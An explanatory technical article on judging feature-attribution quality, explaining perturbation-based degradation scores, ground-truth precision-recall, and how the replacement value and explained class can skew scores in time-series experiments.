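# Why perturbation scores and ground-truth precision-recall disagree about the quality of feature attributions

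## What is a feature attribution, and why is its quality hard to judge?

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. The features might be the pixels of a photograph or the successive readings in a sensor recording. People usually view the numbers as a heatmap laid over the input. Developers use attributions to trace a model's mistakes, and lenders may also come to use them to meet a legal requirement. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one bank's proposal to pick those reasons with feature attributions. If the attribution misdescribes the model, the applicant gets a false reason. Researchers have dozens of procedures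 for computing attributions but no agreed way to tell a good attribution from a bad one.

Suppose a classifier reads a series of 150 measurements, $x_1$ to $x_{150}$, and outputs two class probabilities, $q_0$ and $q_1$, which add up to 1. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses series like this in its experiments. Each series was random noise with a pattern, such as a raised level or a wave, added somewhere in it for 30 or 60 steps. The classes differed in how strong or how long the pattern was. An attribution for one series is another list of 150 numbers, $r_1$ to $r_{150}$, and a large $r_{80}$ means measurement 80 contributed a lot.

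An attribution always concerns one chosen class, usually the class the model predicted. That class stays fixed in later tests, so if altering the series makes the model switch to the other class, we still measure the probability of the original one. Attributions can also have a sign, which is positive if the feature raised the chosen class's probability and negative if it lowered it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the attributions for a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs were positive at the edges of lesions and negative in their interiors.

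With two classes, $q_0 = 1 - q_1$, so anything that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. All three methods described next therefore reverse the sign of every attribution when the class being explained changes. The measurement ranked first for class 1 is then ranked last for class 0. Sorting by absolute size avoids this reversal but mixes evidence for the class with evidence against it.

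### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Feature Occlusion

The Gradients method takes the slope of the chosen class's probability with respect to each measurement:

$$r_i = \frac{\partial q_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the slope method to deep image classifiers. They took slopes of the class's raw score instead of its probability and kept only the size of each slope. Their reasoning starts from a linear model, where each feature has a fixed weight and a larger weight means more influence. A deep network is not linear, but near any given input a linear function approximates it, and the slopes are that function's weights. This approximation can fail farther from the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x,\,0)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At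 $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the method gives the feature no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the remedy, adds up slopes along a whole route. The route begins at a baseline input $x'$, chosen to represent the absence of any signal, and runs in a straight line to the real input:

$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial q_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

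In practice, one takes 20 to 300 small steps along the line, averages the slopes for each feature, and multiplies each average by the feature's change from baseline to input. The usual baseline for images is a black picture. For a standardised series, which has been rescaled to have mean zero, a row of zeros is an obvious candidate. The attributions then sum to $q_c(x) - q_c(x')$, which is called completeness.

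The choice of baseline can change how an attribution divides credit among features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Measured from the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. Measured from (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, because only that feature differs between the baseline and the point.

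Feature Occlusion needs no slopes. It replaces one measurement, or a short run of them, with a neutral value and records how far the probability falls:

$$r_i = q_c(x) - q_c(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced})$$

Occlusion goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's best guess became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. Occlusion works on any model you can query. But if two features carry the same evidence, hiding either one alone may change nothing, so the method can miss both.

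These methods can disagree even on a simple function, such as $f = 0.8(1 - e^{-5x_1}) + 0.2x_2$ at the point (1, 1), with zero as both the baseline and the replacement value. The first term levels off early as $x_1$ increases, and Sarpong and Commey illustrate this behaviour with the same exponential curve.

| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.20 |
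| Feature Occlusion | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Gradients rank $x_2$ first, while the other two methods rank $x_1$ first. All three calculations are correct, but the gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in a feature's current value, and the other two methods measure how much of the output would be lost without that feature.

### Why there is no answer key

Grading a classifier is easy because the test data include the correct labels, but no dataset includes the correct attributions. For example, how much measurement 80 contributed inside a trained network is not recorded anywhere, and it is not given directly by the network's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the general point that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions.

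The gap matters because methods conflict in everyday use. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They counted explanations as disagreeing if the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not if only the raw numbers did, since methods work on different scales. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation had a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another had it counting against. Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, people either applied an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or did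 not know how to decide. These samples are small, but the conflicts are well documented. *GRANITE* (2026) traces them to differences in how methods treat interactions between features and correlations among them, and *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) adds that a single method can give conflicting explanations when its settings change.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a conflict between two explanations usually doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. Their two answers for $x_1 x_2$ are both valid, each relative to its own baseline, and in their view asking which is "correct" amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That seems right, but it doesn't much help someone with two conflicting heatmaps, because a broken method and a sound method with an unusual baseline can produce the same unexpected result.

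An attribution may also look wrong because of what the model has learned. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients highlighted part of the leaf. The network may have learned that such butterflies sit on leaves, in which case the attribution was correct, or the method may have made an error. Every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors caused by altering the data, by the model and by the attribution method. They therefore gave up on testing and derived their method from axioms, which are general properties any attribution method ought to have. Axioms can rule out some bad methods, but they don't determine the correct attribution for a given series or which baseline to use.

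### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Attribution quality is hard to judge partly because calling an attribution "good" can mean several things. It can mean that the model relies on the features the attribution ranks highly. Model reliance, the extent to which the output depends on a feature, is a property of one particular trained model. A "good" attribution can also be one whose highly ranked features separate the classes in the data, which doesn't depend on any model. Or it can be one whose heatmap makes sense to a person, which is called plausibility.

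In the running case, suppose the pattern occupies steps 41 to 100. All sixty steps may carry evidence about the class, but a trained network might use only the first ten. An engineer looking at the plot might instead notice a tall spike at step 120 that is only noise. The best attribution would therefore differ depending on whether it is meant to show which steps carry evidence, which steps the network uses, or which steps draw the engineer's attention.

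In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used a real dataset to distinguish how much a model relies on a feature from how informative that feature is. They trained a linear model on survey records of 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Then they computed Shapley values, which share out credit by averaging a feature's effect over every order in which the features could become known. Body mass index got zero credit from the version that breaks the correlations between features, but some credit from the version that preserves them, because it is correlated with features the model does use. They call the first version "true to the model" and the second "true to the data".

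Neither the true-to-the-model nor the true-to-the-data ranking did better on both datasets. On loan records, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's features to the average in order of attributed importance, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster under the true-to-the-model ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because for a linear model that ranking puts first exactly those features whose resetting changes the output most. A test that alters a model's inputs will favour attributions built around the model's response to altered inputs. On leukaemia data, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the true-to-the-data ranking recovered more of the 40. A test that counts recovered causes will favour attributions that follow the data.

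The distinction is still in use. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a system that estimates attributions from the data and the model's recorded predictions without querying the model, so its results can only be true to the data.

A heatmap can just as easily look plausible without reflecting what the model relies on. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They planted shortcuts in the training pictures, such as a coloured square in the corner that tended to match the class. Some of the training procedures penalised any attribution that fell outside the garment. On average, these raised a measure of how well the heatmaps matched the garment by up to 14 percentage points. These procedures did much less to reduce reliance on the shortcut, since accuracy on pictures where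 it no longer matched the class rose by at most 1.6 points. Training the models on pictures of the garment alone raised that accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average.

### Faithfulness, fidelity, correctness

Researchers use overlapping terms for these questions. In its strict sense, faithfulness concerns the model. Shanklin and colleagues define it as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. They note that other authors call this fidelity or completeness, which is also the name of the summing property of Integrated Gradients. Dembinsky and colleagues use faithfulness and fidelity interchangeably. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, prefer the term correctness and apply it both to tests that alter the input and to tests that compare an attribution with a known location in the data.

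That second kind of test is informative about the model only if the model used the features at that location. Dembinsky and colleagues also measure overlap with a known region, the outline of the garment, but they call the result plausibility. Nearly the same calculation therefore has two names that are supposed to mean opposite things.

Even people who agree to ask only about the model can reach opposite verdicts. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for several standard criteria, including sufficiency, which measures how much of the prediction remains when only the selected features are kept, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much is lost when they are removed. Suppose a model outputs 0.8 if feature A or feature B is present, plus 0.2 if C is present, and the input has all three. Keeping only A leaves 0.8 of the output and keeping only C leaves 0.2, so A scores higher on sufficiency.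 Removing A changes nothing, because B is still there, while removing C lowers the output by 0.2, so C scores higher on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing a criterion is a substantive decision that needs its own justification.

### Two families of scores

Most methods for scoring attributions use either perturbation or ground truth. A perturbation score, such as the degradation score, measures how the model's output changes as features are altered in order of their attributed importance. A ground-truth score measures how well the attribution's ranking matches the known location of the class-separating feature, for instance by precision and recall, so it generally requires synthetic data.

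In their 2025 experiments, Baer and colleagues expected perturbation scores and ground-truth precision-recall to agree, though they acknowledged that the two measure distinct properties. If an attribution has found the pattern that separates the classes, and the classifier is accurate, altering that pattern should make the prediction worse. Anyone who reports a perturbation score on real data as evidence that an attribution found the right features relies on the same expectation.

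## How does a perturbation score work?

To compute a perturbation score, you alter the input a little at a time, starting with the features the attribution ranks highest, and record the model's prediction after each change. Baer and colleagues use the degradation score (DS) in their experiments, which compares a run in this order with a run in the reverse order.

### Two curves and the gap between them

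Suppose a classifier gives a series of 150 measurements a probability of 0.95 for class 1, and an attribution ranks the measurements by how much they contributed to that class. Replace the top 30 with zeros, run the model on the altered series and note the new probability of class 1. Then replace the next 30 as well, and carry on until all 150 are zeros. This order is most relevant first (MoRF). For the second run, restore the original series and work up from the bottom of the ranking, which is least relevant first (LeRF). The model and the ranking stay the same throughout. The results might be:

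| Measurements altered | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, MoRF | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Probability, LeRF | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gap | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Each row of probabilities is a perturbation curve (PC), and DS is the average gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\mathrm{PC}_{\mathrm{LeRF},i} - \mathrm{PC}_{\mathrm{MoRF},i}\right)$$

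Here $m$ is the number of steps, so DS is 2.19 / 5, or about 0.44. The score lies between −1 and 1. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) treats a positive score as a sign of a correct attribution and a negative score as a sign of a flawed one. A score of zero means the order of alteration made no difference on average.

Reversing the ranking swaps the curves and changes the score to −0.44. A random ranking scores zero on average because its reverse is equally random. But the score can also be zero when the curves cross and an early gap cancels a later one, or when the replacement value never changes the prediction.

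In a complete run, both curves end at the same point because both finish with the same row of zeros. The last gap is therefore always zero, so DS can't reach 1. Its maximum is 0.8 with five steps and 0.993 with 150.

### From flipped pixels to time series

The procedure was first used on handwritten digits. Bach and colleagues had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the prediction back through a network layer by layer, and they wanted to show that its heatmaps highlighted what the classifier used. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) calls their test pixel flipping. Each pixel was either on or off, so altering it meant switching it.

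Because a pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite state, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced squares nine pixels wide with random colours. They altered the 100 highest-ranked squares, about 16% of each picture, and averaged the fall in the class score over the steps. This average is called the "area over the perturbation curve". Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of them had helped to develop, scored highest on all three photograph collections. On one collection, heatmaps made from gradients scored lower than a random order.

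Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test its other common names, deletion and insertion. Their deletion score is the area under the MoRF curve, and lower is better. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred picture and restored the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. They wanted a test that didn't depend on human outlines of objects, since a model may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it.

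Insertion can produce the same series as the LeRF run, in reverse order. A blank series with its 30 most important measurements restored is the same as the original series with its 120 least important measurements blanked. The catalogue of evaluation methods from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) therefore treats insertion and deletion as equivalent once the order is swapped. This holds only if both use the same replacement value, and Petsiuk and colleagues used grey for deletion but blur for insertion.

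For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, used the two criteria that Shanklin and colleagues later showed could conflict. Write $q(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class and $r$ for the words the attribution selects:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = q(x) - q(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = q(x) - q(r \text{ alone})$$

Defined this way, sufficiency is a loss, so a lower value is better. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Comprehensiveness is the drop along a MoRF curve, and sufficiency is the drop along a LeRF curve once only the top words remain. If you averaged over every cut-off and removed words the same way, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency would equal DS.

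The name "degradation score" comes from *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020), which used it for the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, measured on photographs. Samek and colleagues had already defined the same area in a 2015 appendix, mainly to choose a way of altering pictures. Schulz and colleagues used it to rank attribution methods, including one of their own, which came first in three of four comparisons. They had tuned their method's settings on the degradation test, so its lead on that test is weaker evidence than its lead on their separate test of whether heatmaps highlighted the object.

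Schlegel and colleagues brought perturbation tests to time series in 2019, measuring how much a classifier's accuracy fell. *Perturbation Effect* (Šimić, Sabol and Veas, 2022) showed that the usual MoRF (most relevant first) measure could mislead on time series unless the test also considered the low-ranked features.

### Why alter the unimportant features?

A second curve is useful because some alterations change the prediction wherever you make them. Suppose that setting any 30 features to zero cuts the classifier's probability from 0.95 to 0.10. The MoRF curve then falls at once, but the LeRF curve falls just as fast, so DS is zero. The MoRF curve alone would have made the attribution look excellent.

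In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) report classifiers whose probability for a class dropped from 1 to 0 after minimal alterations, regardless of how relevant the altered measurements were. They attribute the drops to the unfamiliar inputs that a badly chosen replacement value creates.

Schulz and colleagues give a related reason, which they credit to Marco Ancona and colleagues. A neural network can be sensitive to tiny changes, so a method could produce a steep MoRF curve by picking spots where changes disrupt the network, even if those spots contain no meaningful evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. They preferred grey to blur because a good classifier could usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

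The LeRF run is a harder test of the attribution, because the prediction has to survive while most of the input is replaced. Adding it prevents a MoRF collapse from counting as success when any alteration would have caused it. If every alteration ruins the prediction, though, DS is close to zero for good and bad attributions alike, and you learn only that the replacement value was unsuitable.

DS also treats all steps equally. A gap of 0.5 at the first two steps adds as much as a gap of 0.5 at the third and fourth, even though the first two involve the features with the most extreme attribution scores. Šimić and colleagues therefore use a "decaying" version that gives early gaps more weight. They pair it with a measure of how consistently an attribution method separates important from unimportant features across a dataset, because a method can have a high average score and still fail on many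 series.

### Choices that change the score

Two people can compute a perturbation score for the same attribution and get different numbers, because the recipe leaves several settings open. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, used one score called AUC Difference, which is the insertion area minus the deletion area and so belongs to the same family as DS. Its settings differ from those in the earlier tests:

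| Test | Step | Share altered |
|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | one 9 × 9 pixel square | about 16% |
| Schulz and colleagues | one 8 × 8 or 14 × 14 pixel tile | all |
| DeYoung and colleagues | five cut-offs, from 1% to 50% of words | up to 50% |
| Papadeas and colleagues, AUC Difference | 4% of the series | all |

Step size matters when features work together. In the earlier example where either feature A or feature B was enough, only altering both at once produces a large drop. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows the same effect in heatmaps made by covering parts of a photograph, where only the larger patches brought out the main subject. Small steps give a more detailed curve but require more runs of the model. Altering 150 measurements one at a time in both orders takes about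 300 runs per series, compared with ten when you alter 30 at a time.

Step size may matter less than other settings. Šimić and colleagues found that it affected their evaluations less than the replacement value did. In Schulz and colleagues' results for one image network, moving from small tiles to large ones changed most scores by 0.03 or less. Their own method won on small tiles, 0.573 to 0.565, and lost on large ones, 0.573 to 0.577, but gaps this small are weak evidence that one method is better.

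If the test stops after altering 16% of the picture, the MoRF curve depends only on the top of the ranking, which may be all that a reader of the heatmap cares about. A full run also tests how the attribution orders the middle and the bottom.

#### Signed or absolute ranking

A signed ranking places the features that count against the class at the bottom, so the LeRF run removes them first and the probability can rise above its starting value. An absolute ranking mixes these features with the ones that support the class, so their effects may cancel.

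Take a model that starts from 0.5, adds 0.3 if feature A is present, subtracts 0.2 for B and adds 0.1 for C. With all three present the output is 0.7, and the correct attributions are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1. Removing one feature at a time gives:

| Ranking | MoRF curve | LeRF curve | DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: A, C, B | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Absolute: A, B, C | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.13 |

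Both rows use the same attribution, which is entirely correct. If you explain the other class instead, whose probability is one minus this output, the signed ranking reverses and DS stays at 0.33, but the absolute ranking stays the same and DS becomes −0.13. With two classes, absolute ranking can therefore make a correct attribution look worse than random just because of which class you explain.

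With the Gradients method, you can't tell from a slope's sign alone whether replacing a measurement with zero will lower the probability, because that also depends on whether the measurement is above or below zero. Consistent with this, Schulz and colleagues found that on one image network, signed slopes scored 0.002, about the same as a random ranking, while the same slopes without their signs scored 0.287. They also ranked each tile by the sum of its attributions, so positive and negative slopes within a tile could cancel.

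Papadeas and colleagues compared two scores that treat negative attributions differently. AUC Difference ranks measurements by the absolute value of their attributions. InterpretTime alters only measurements with positive attributions, which Papadeas and colleagues warn may not be enough to change the prediction much. They applied both scores to SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values and needs a "background" series to supply values for missing measurements. The scores usually agreed, but not for one classifier on GunPoint, a set of 150-step recordings of people drawing a gun or pointing a finger. For that classifier, a background made from the average training series scored better on AUC Difference, while a row of zeros scored better on InterpretTime.

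Papadeas and colleagues then tracked accuracy during the InterpretTime run for the average background. Accuracy dipped slightly and rose again as the alterations continued, but it never fell to chance level, although the test assumes it will. This might be because the run didn't alter the negative evidence, but the experiment can't determine whether that was the cause. The two scores also use different replacement values, and Papadeas and colleagues left out the noisy training data that InterpretTime's designers recommend.

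#### Probability or logit

A model computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For a confident prediction, this conversion flattens the start of the curve. With two classes, a logit difference of 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.998. Reducing the difference to 3 lowers the probability only to 0.953, but reducing it from 3 to 0 lowers the probability to 0.5. The second drop is about ten times as large as the first, even though both alterations removed the same amount of evidence.

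Logits avoid this flattening, but they have no fixed range, so DS would no longer lie between −1 and 1 and models would be hard to compare. As a compromise, Schulz and colleagues rescaled the probabilities so that 1 was the model's average confidence on intact pictures and 0 was its average output on fully altered ones.

Others measure performance across a whole dataset instead of the probability for each input. *Signal or noise?* studied networks that classify heart recordings and used AUROC, which measures how well a classifier separates classes. Guessing scores 0.5. After the researchers altered the top-ranked 30% of the input, AUROC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, but only to 0.92 for GradCAM, which produces coarser heatmaps. A drop in AUROC can come from a few predictions collapsing or from many weakening slightly, and only the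 individual curves would show which.

### What the number estimates

A perturbation score estimates how one model's output responds to one sequence of edits, and the attribution determines only the order of those edits. If one method assigns three measurements the values 0.9, 0.05 and 0.01, and another assigns them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, both get the same DS, even though they assign very different contributions to each measurement.

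The sequence also covers very little of the model's behaviour. A complete run on 150 measurements, one at a time in both orders, produces only 299 different altered series, out of about $10^{45}$ ways to choose which measurements to set to zero. Two features that matter only in combination may not both be missing until late in the run, when so much else has been removed that their joint effect no longer shows.

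Petsiuk and colleagues call deletion and insertion "causal metrics", which is fair in the narrow sense that the edits cause the changes in output. But Samek and colleagues point out that the gap between the curves depends on the quality of the heatmap, the classifier and the way of altering the input, so a low score could come from any of the three. Comparing two attribution methods on the same model, with the same inputs and settings, removes some of this ambiguity, but comparing scores across models or datasets does not.

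### Why a fast drop scores well

In their work on class-dependent perturbation effects, Baer and colleagues describe the perturbation curve as measuring both correctness and compactness. An explanation is compact if altering just a few top-ranked features undoes the prediction. Compact explanations score well on DS because it averages over the whole run, so a drop at the first step lowers the MoRF curve at every later step too.

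The size of the reward is easy to work out in a simple case. Let a model use $s$ of $N$ measurements equally, so that its probability falls in equal steps from 1 to 0 as you alter them, and let the attribution rank all $s$ first. Altering one measurement at a time gives

$$\mathrm{DS} = 1 - \frac{s}{N}$$

When the attribution is perfect and the series has 150 measurements, DS is 0.93 for a model that uses 10 of them, 0.60 for one that uses 60, and zero for one that uses all 150 equally. DS is zero in the last case because every perturbation order produces the same curve. A low DS may therefore mean only that the model relies on many measurements.

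Samek and colleagues argue that a good heatmap should be sparse and highlight only the relevant parts, and they measured sparsity separately, by the size of each heatmap's image file. A short list of decisive features is useful to a reader who has to check a heatmap by eye. It is less useful for finding all the evidence the model could draw on, since a heatmap that marks one decisive spot can score higher than one that marks all of it.

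Which kind of map scores better also depends on the curve you use. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested one attribution method at several levels of detail on 1,000 photographs and found that sharper maps did better on deletion, while more spread-out maps did better on insertion. Insertion starts from an almost empty picture, where a broad map restores useful secondary information sooner. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) found that the first few steps largely determine both scores. DS combines the two kinds of curve, so it can be unclear from DS alone which one an attribution did well on.

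Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a related problem in newer language-model tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution. A method that assigns higher attributions overall keeps more of the text, which alone can raise its sufficiency score. Their correction rescales the attributions so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, and tests the methods at different shares. Doing well on sufficiency when few words remain suggests that a method finds compact evidence, while doing well on comprehensiveness across all shares suggests broader coverage. Their own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method consistently led on sufficiency.

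## Why do perturbation scores change with the class and the replacement value?

Perturbation tests delete information by setting measurements to zero. But a classifier can't distinguish a deleted measurement from a real reading of zero, and a stretch of zeros may look more like one class than the other. In their study of class-dependent perturbation effects, Baer and colleagues found that on some datasets, almost all of an attribution method's average score came from one class.

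They took four datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled time series. FordA and FordB contain 500-step engine recordings, with and without the symptom of a fault. Wafer has 152-step sensor recordings in two classes, and ElectricDevices has 96-step recordings in seven. They trained two kinds of neural network, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset, with test accuracy ranging from 70% on ElectricDevices to 99.8% on Wafer. They drew 300 test series per class and explained each prediction with five methods: Gradients, Integrated Gradients, Feature Occlusion, SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients.

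They altered each series 2% at a time, in both orders, and stopped at half. Their six named replacements were:

| Name | What replaces a measurement |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| SubMean | the mean of the stretch ending at that step, 10% of the series long |
| Gauss | a random draw with the series' own mean and spread |
| Unif | a random value between the series' minimum and maximum |
| Opp | the same value with its sign reversed |
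| Inv | the series' maximum minus the value |

They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2. The archive's series have mean zero and standard deviation one, so 0 is an average reading and 2 is an unusually high one.

### Penalising a gap between classes

An average over all series hides differences between classes, so Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty to get a class-adjusted degradation score:

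$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \alpha\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\right|$$

The bars mark averages, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily a gap between classes counts. The paper uses $\alpha = 1$. In its example, an attribution method scores a perfect 1 on class 1 and averages 0 on class 0. The overall average of 0.5 looks moderately good, but subtracting the penalty, also 0.5, gives a $\mathrm{DS}_c$ of 0.

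When $\alpha = 1$ and both classes have equally many series, $\mathrm{DS}_c$ is simply the lower of the two class means, because subtracting half the gap from the midpoint of two numbers leaves the smaller one. That makes it possible to work out both class means from the published averages. For Feature Occlusion on the InceptionTime networks, they are approximately:

| Dataset | Replacement | Average DS | Lower class mean ($\mathrm{DS}_c$) | Higher class mean |
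|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordA | Inv | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.036 |
| FordB | Gauss | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| FordB | Zero | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | Zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| Wafer | Gauss | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.011 |

On FordA, replacing values with zeros gave Feature Occlusion its best average score of any named replacement, but that average came entirely from one of the two classes. On Wafer, with Gaussian noise as the replacement, one class scored about zero and the other scored −0.419, as if the attribution had ranked that class's measurements backwards.

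Baer and colleagues conclude that the replacements with the best averages often have the largest class gaps. On the Ford datasets, this follows partly from how the two numbers are calculated. If one class scores about zero whatever the replacement, the gap is always about twice the average, so the replacement with the highest average also has the largest gap. This still matters in practice, because choosing a replacement by its average then means choosing the one with the most uneven results.

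The scores for individual series on FordB suggest that the test was at fault. With the SubMean replacement, all the attribution methods scored around zero on class 0 series. On class 1 series, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and Feature Occlusion had mostly positive scores, while Gradients and SmoothGrad had mostly negative ones. One method scoring zero on class 0 might have failed there, but it is less likely that five methods that differed so much on class 1 all became equally uninformative on class 0. More probably, the replacement hardly changed the predictions for class 0, so no ranking could score well or badly.

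When scores differ between classes, the average score also depends on how common each class is. About 89% of Wafer's test series belong to one class. With the same network and attributions, the average over the whole test set would be about 0.48 if that class had the higher mean for zeros in the table, and about 0.07 if it had the lower one.

ElectricDevices seemed less affected. Feature Occlusion on ResNet averaged 0.272 with SubMean, and 0.219 after the penalty. But with more than two classes, the penalty $\Delta$ is half the average gap over all pairs of classes, so a single low-scoring class has less effect on it. If six classes scored 0.30 and the seventh scored 0, the average would be 0.257 and $\mathrm{DS}_c$ would be 0.214, close to the reported figures even though the test failed completely for one class. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may underestimate class effects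 when there are more than two classes.

### How a replacement can support a class

Baer and colleagues propose that a network learns to associate certain values with certain classes. If it associates zeros with class 0, inserting zeros into a class 0 series supports the prediction, regardless of how good the attribution is.

A small model shows the effect. Suppose a classifier uses 60 of 150 measurements, and its probability for class 1 is their average. Those 60 measurements are all 1 in a class 1 series and all 0 in a class 0 series. The attribution is perfect and ranks the 60 first for both classes. Altering one measurement at a time until none are left gives:

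| Replacement value | DS, class 1 | DS, class 0 | Average | $\mathrm{DS}_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Replacing values with zeros changes nothing in a class 0 series, so both of its curves stay flat at a probability of 1. Replacing them with ones has the same effect in class 1. Only the value halfway between the classes affects both equally. You can't see this difference in the average, which is 0.30 in every row.

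In a real network, nobody knows where the halfway value is, or whether there is one. On FordA and FordB, the constant 0.5 often gave the best class-adjusted scores, which suggests that zero wasn't neutral for those networks. Scores on Wafer were much more sensitive to the replacement value. For Feature Occlusion on InceptionTime, moving the replacement by half a standard deviation, from −1 to −0.5, raised the lower class mean from −0.337 to 0.018, even though the attributions were identical. Baer and colleagues infer the learned associations from scores like these, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis, though it fits the pattern well.

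Before those experiments, Schlegel and colleagues had warned in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) that a zero could itself indicate an anomaly.

Jain, Salman and colleagues gave the clearest early demonstration, using images, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They blacked out square patches of photographs and tracked the predictions of a ResNet. As they removed more patches, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like. They called this effect missingness bias. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions had little to do with the original subject.

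They then tested attributions from LIME, a method that switches regions of an input on and off and fits a simple model to the results. They blacked out the regions ranked highest by four sources: the ResNet's own attributions, those of a second ResNet, those of a different kind of network, and random numbers. All four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, so the test didn't distinguish real attributions from random ones.

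The result was different for a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of separate patches. Jain and colleagues could leave patches out of the set without putting anything in their place. Removing patches in the order given by the transformer's own attributions then changed its predictions fastest, and removing them in a random order had little effect. This is good evidence that the filler caused the earlier result. The same fix isn't possible for the time-series networks in Baer and colleagues' experiments, because they slide filters along an unbroken series and need a number at every step.

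Missingness bias may look different with two classes than with a thousand. In a large photograph collection, black squares rarely resemble the correct class, so they weaken almost every prediction. With two classes, a filler that resembles one of them will preserve predictions of that class and weaken predictions of the other.

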